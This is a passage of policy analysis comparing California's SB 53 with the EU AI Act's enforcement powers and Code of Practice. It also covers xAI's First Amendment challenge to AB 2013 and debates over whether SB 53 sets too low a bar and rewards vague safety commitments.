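Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Under the code, a developer writes its own safety framework, as in California, but it also sends the AI Office a detailed report on each model. OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework a "publicly available summary" of the framework it uses for the EU, so European officials may see commitments that Californians cannot.

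The code also limits a developer's ability to defend an outdated claim by pointing to its date. OpenAI has committed to updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks "has been materially undermined". For its most capable models, it will consider at least every six months whether an update is needed. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so a rating that was accurate at release can stay on the developer's website after the evidence has changed, although the developer could face legal trouble for repeating it.

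The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An accurate, carefully scoped claim could still be an incomplete answer if the company leaves out a relevant test.

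The EU's AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. That exemption could protect OpenAI over the unreleased model that took part in the July hack, but it is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

### xAI's compelled speech argument

Developers may also argue that a state cannot force them to speak. Another California law, AB 2013, requires companies that offer generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued, but did not make a final ruling on either argument.

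States can usually require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its products. Courts are more skeptical when a state makes a company give its views on a contested subject. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled that parts of a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and deal with hate speech and misinformation. X, which Elon Musk also controlled, brought that case.

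A developer could make the same argument about SB 53, because experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. California would reply that the law requires test results and company procedures, which are facts about a product on sale. It could add that SB 53 does not require a developer to hold a particular view of the risk or set its thresholds at a particular level. The lack of a minimum standard may therefore help the law survive a First Amendment challenge.

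### Does SB 53 set the bar too low?

Critics often object to the same feature. Johnston told Fortune in February that an SB 53 violation would be embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it, and can change it as needed.

The text largely supports him. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches outside assessments, for example, but not to commission any. The law also allows large differences in detail. *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex is also good at coding* notes that OpenAI published 33 pages on its new model the same day Anthropic published a 212-page system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Page counts are a crude measure, and OpenAI's model had a narrower purpose, but both documents could satisfy the same short list of required contents.

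Developers can also lower their own standards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines, according to KQED. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the change and gives a reason.

Supporters can reply that SB 53 was meant to increase transparency, and that legislators wrote in it that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". A stricter law might not have passed, since Newsom had vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. Publication also helps outsiders check developers. The Midas Project had no power to demand documents, but it was able to compare OpenAI's framework with the system card and raise a serious question within days.

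That kind of scrutiny works only if the framework contains commitments specific enough to break. SB 53 is useful for exposing broken promises but offers weak protection against a developer that promises little. California's work on mandatory standards suggests that the state sees this problem too.

### Does liability reward saying less?

The LessWrong post on GPT-5.3-Codex says OpenAI probably broke the law, but its second criticism is that SB 53 punishes the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A competitor with a vaguer framework would have had nothing to violate. Lawyers already give companies a similar reason to be careful with broad public claims when they warn about "scope mismatch."

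SB 53 limits this incentive in two ways. It prohibits a large developer from leaving a required subject out of its framework or report. It also protects a developer that publishes an honest, reasonable assessment, even if the assessment turns out to be wrong. The developer therefore faces little risk in accurately reporting how a model did in a test, including the failures.

The post also argues that the fines are too small to delay a release by even a day. If so, they are probably also too small to make a company rewrite its framework. Lawsuits under other laws and news reports that a company had broken its own safety rules would put more pressure on it.

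The criticism is much stronger for promises about the future. A developer that writes "we will halt development" is bound by that promise with no good-faith exception, while one that writes "we may seek outside advice" will comply almost whatever it does. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to be precise about past tests and vague about future actions. OpenAI's two frameworks fit that pattern, though one company's documents are not enough to establish a trend.

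A good-faith exception for compliance would reduce the problem, but it would also make the commitments easier to escape. A legal minimum would be a better remedy, because a developer could not reduce its duties by writing less. The EU's code comes closer to this than SB 53 does because it requires developers to define measurable levels of risk and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, but developers still decide how much risk to accept.
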